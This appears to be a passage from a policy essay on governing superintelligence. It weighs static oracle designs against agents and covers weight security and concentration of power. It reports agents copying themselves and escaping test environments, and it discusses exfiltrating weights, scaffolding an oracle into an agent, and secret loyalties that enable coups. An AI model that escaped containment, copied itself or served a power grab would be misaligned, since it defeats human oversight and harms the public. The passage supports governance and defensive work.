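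If the company with the unattended research agent found on day 11 of the thirty-day run that the agent had copied itself elsewhere, New York's law would require a report by day 14 and California's by day 26. Neither law would have required the company to ask permission before the run. In Europe, Reuters reported in December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that had escaped test environments. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, the law is weakest before release, when a developer's most capable agents may already be running.

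Talks between the United States and China have produced less than a treaty would need. In September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. After a second meeting in November, President Trump said the two countries had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Such a rule would limit AI agency, but Voice of America did not find it in any written statement from the talks.

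Governments may have little time to do more. In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that AI doing its own research could compress years of progress into months. Their paper cites figures from Anthropic, where the share of research and development that AI did with only light human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August (reported in Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*).

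### Keeping a static system static

Even if governments stopped every rival and allowed one static superintelligence, they would have to keep it static. Someone who copied its weights could put them in a scaffold and have an agent the same day. Limits on training would not prevent this, because a scaffold needs no training. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody can recall weights once a developer has released them, so for existing models their treaty limits only further training, to 10²³ operations. They say that controlling how people run models would take more invasive measures. Aguirre's limit on running speed would slow the largest agents, but an agent on 10,000 H100s would use only a tenth of the computing speed he allows.

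Keeping the weights secure is therefore very important. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes. A thief could send that over an office connection of one gigabit per second in about four and a half hours. If the hardware limited all outgoing traffic to a thousandth of that speed, it would take about six months. An oracle could easily work under that limit, which allows about 20,000 words of text per second, but it would be too slow for an agent that exchanged video and large files with the outside world. This is a security advantage of static designs, although a dishonest employee could still carry the weights out on a drive.

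The owner can also add the scaffold without stealing anything, as LawZero plans to do with its own predictor. Liability is a weaker deterrent when the damage could exceed what the owner can pay. Suppose turning an oracle into an agent would earn its owner $10 billion, with a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, so the conversion is bad for society. But if the company could pay at most $300 billion before going bankrupt, it would expect to pay only $3 billion in damages and still profit. Aguirre's plan partly addresses this by letting courts halt dangerous projects in advance and holding executives personally responsible.

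Retraining is another risk, because a small change in training, such as rewarding answers that users like, could bring back the incentives that Scientist AI is supposed to avoid. An audit of last year's version doesn't show what this year's version has learned. Aguirre describes chips that could produce a cryptographic proof of which code and data went into a model. This would be useful for Scientist AI, because outsiders can't easily tell from a predictor's answers whether its developers rewarded it for the effects of those answers. Experts would still have to decide whether the code was safe.

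Auditors should also test the system with a scaffold attached, inside a sealed environment, to learn how dangerous an agent it would make. If it would make a very capable agent, it would need much tighter security than its harmless everyday behaviour suggests. Chips that can communicate only with an approved list of other chips would make it harder to secretly turn the system into an agent.

### Who may ask the questions

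Even if a superintelligence remained static, it would give great power to anyone who had sole access to its answers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. AI workers loyal to one leader could replace the soldiers and officials who might have refused illegal orders. Developers could build secret loyalties into AI systems. A few people could also have sole use of the most powerful abilities, such as planning or hacking.

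A static design largely removes the danger of loyal AI workers, because people still have to carry out the orders. A secret loyalty could still bias the system's advice, for example by making it slightly worse for one politician's opponents. If a group seeking power mainly needs a good plan, sole access to a static system is just as dangerous as sole access to an agent.

A single company is most likely to control the static system at first, since companies are building these systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes an executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to an unreleased system and gradually start using it for their own ends. With a static system, they would need more human help than with agents, so more people might object or tell outsiders. But a company that sold answers could read its customers' questions and learn what its competitors and its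 own government were planning.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if growth keeps speeding up, a small lead also grows, even when everyone follows the same path. Suppose each group's power is proportional to 1 divided by the number of months it has left until some date, and the leader's date is one month earlier than the other group's. The leader is about 4% more powerful when the groups have 23 and 24 months left, and twice as powerful when they have one and two months left. Real growth would hit limits, but a few months of private access could matter far more than they seem to at the start.

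A democratic state is a better choice than a company to control the system because it has courts, elections and a parliament that can question those in charge. But a government with sole access could use the system to find and defeat its opponents before an election. The government might also not fully control the system. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that AI makes a state more capable while making its leaders depend on the companies that supply it. Backup arrangements help only if no single group can block all of them. For example, a government might have a second supplier, a legal power to shut the system down and a plan for working without it, but one cloud company could block all three if they all needed its cooperation.

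Other states would also feel threatened. Aguirre doubts that any existing institution could develop such a system without inviting an attack. Joint control by an international body would do most to reduce that fear. His licensing scheme could support it, since the chips could require signatures from several governments before running, so no member could question the system in private. But joint control would be slow, and it would exclude countries without a signature. If copies of an agent were spreading and two members disagreed about whether to ask the oracle how to disable them, the answer might come too late.

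Open access would end the monopoly, but if it includes downloading the weights, anyone can remove the safeguards and add a scaffold, which defeats the purpose of a static design. *Engineering the future* also argues that open models probably wouldn't spread power very widely, since a few companies still dominate operating systems despite free alternatives.

A public service that lets everyone ask questions while the weights stay locked away is much safer. Someone would still have to decide which questions to refuse, which would give them a lot of power. A jointly run service could publish its rules and a record of its refusals, so people could at least see what it was withholding and from whom. People would also benefit unequally from the same answers, because an army or a large company can act on advice that a private citizen doesn't have the means to follow.
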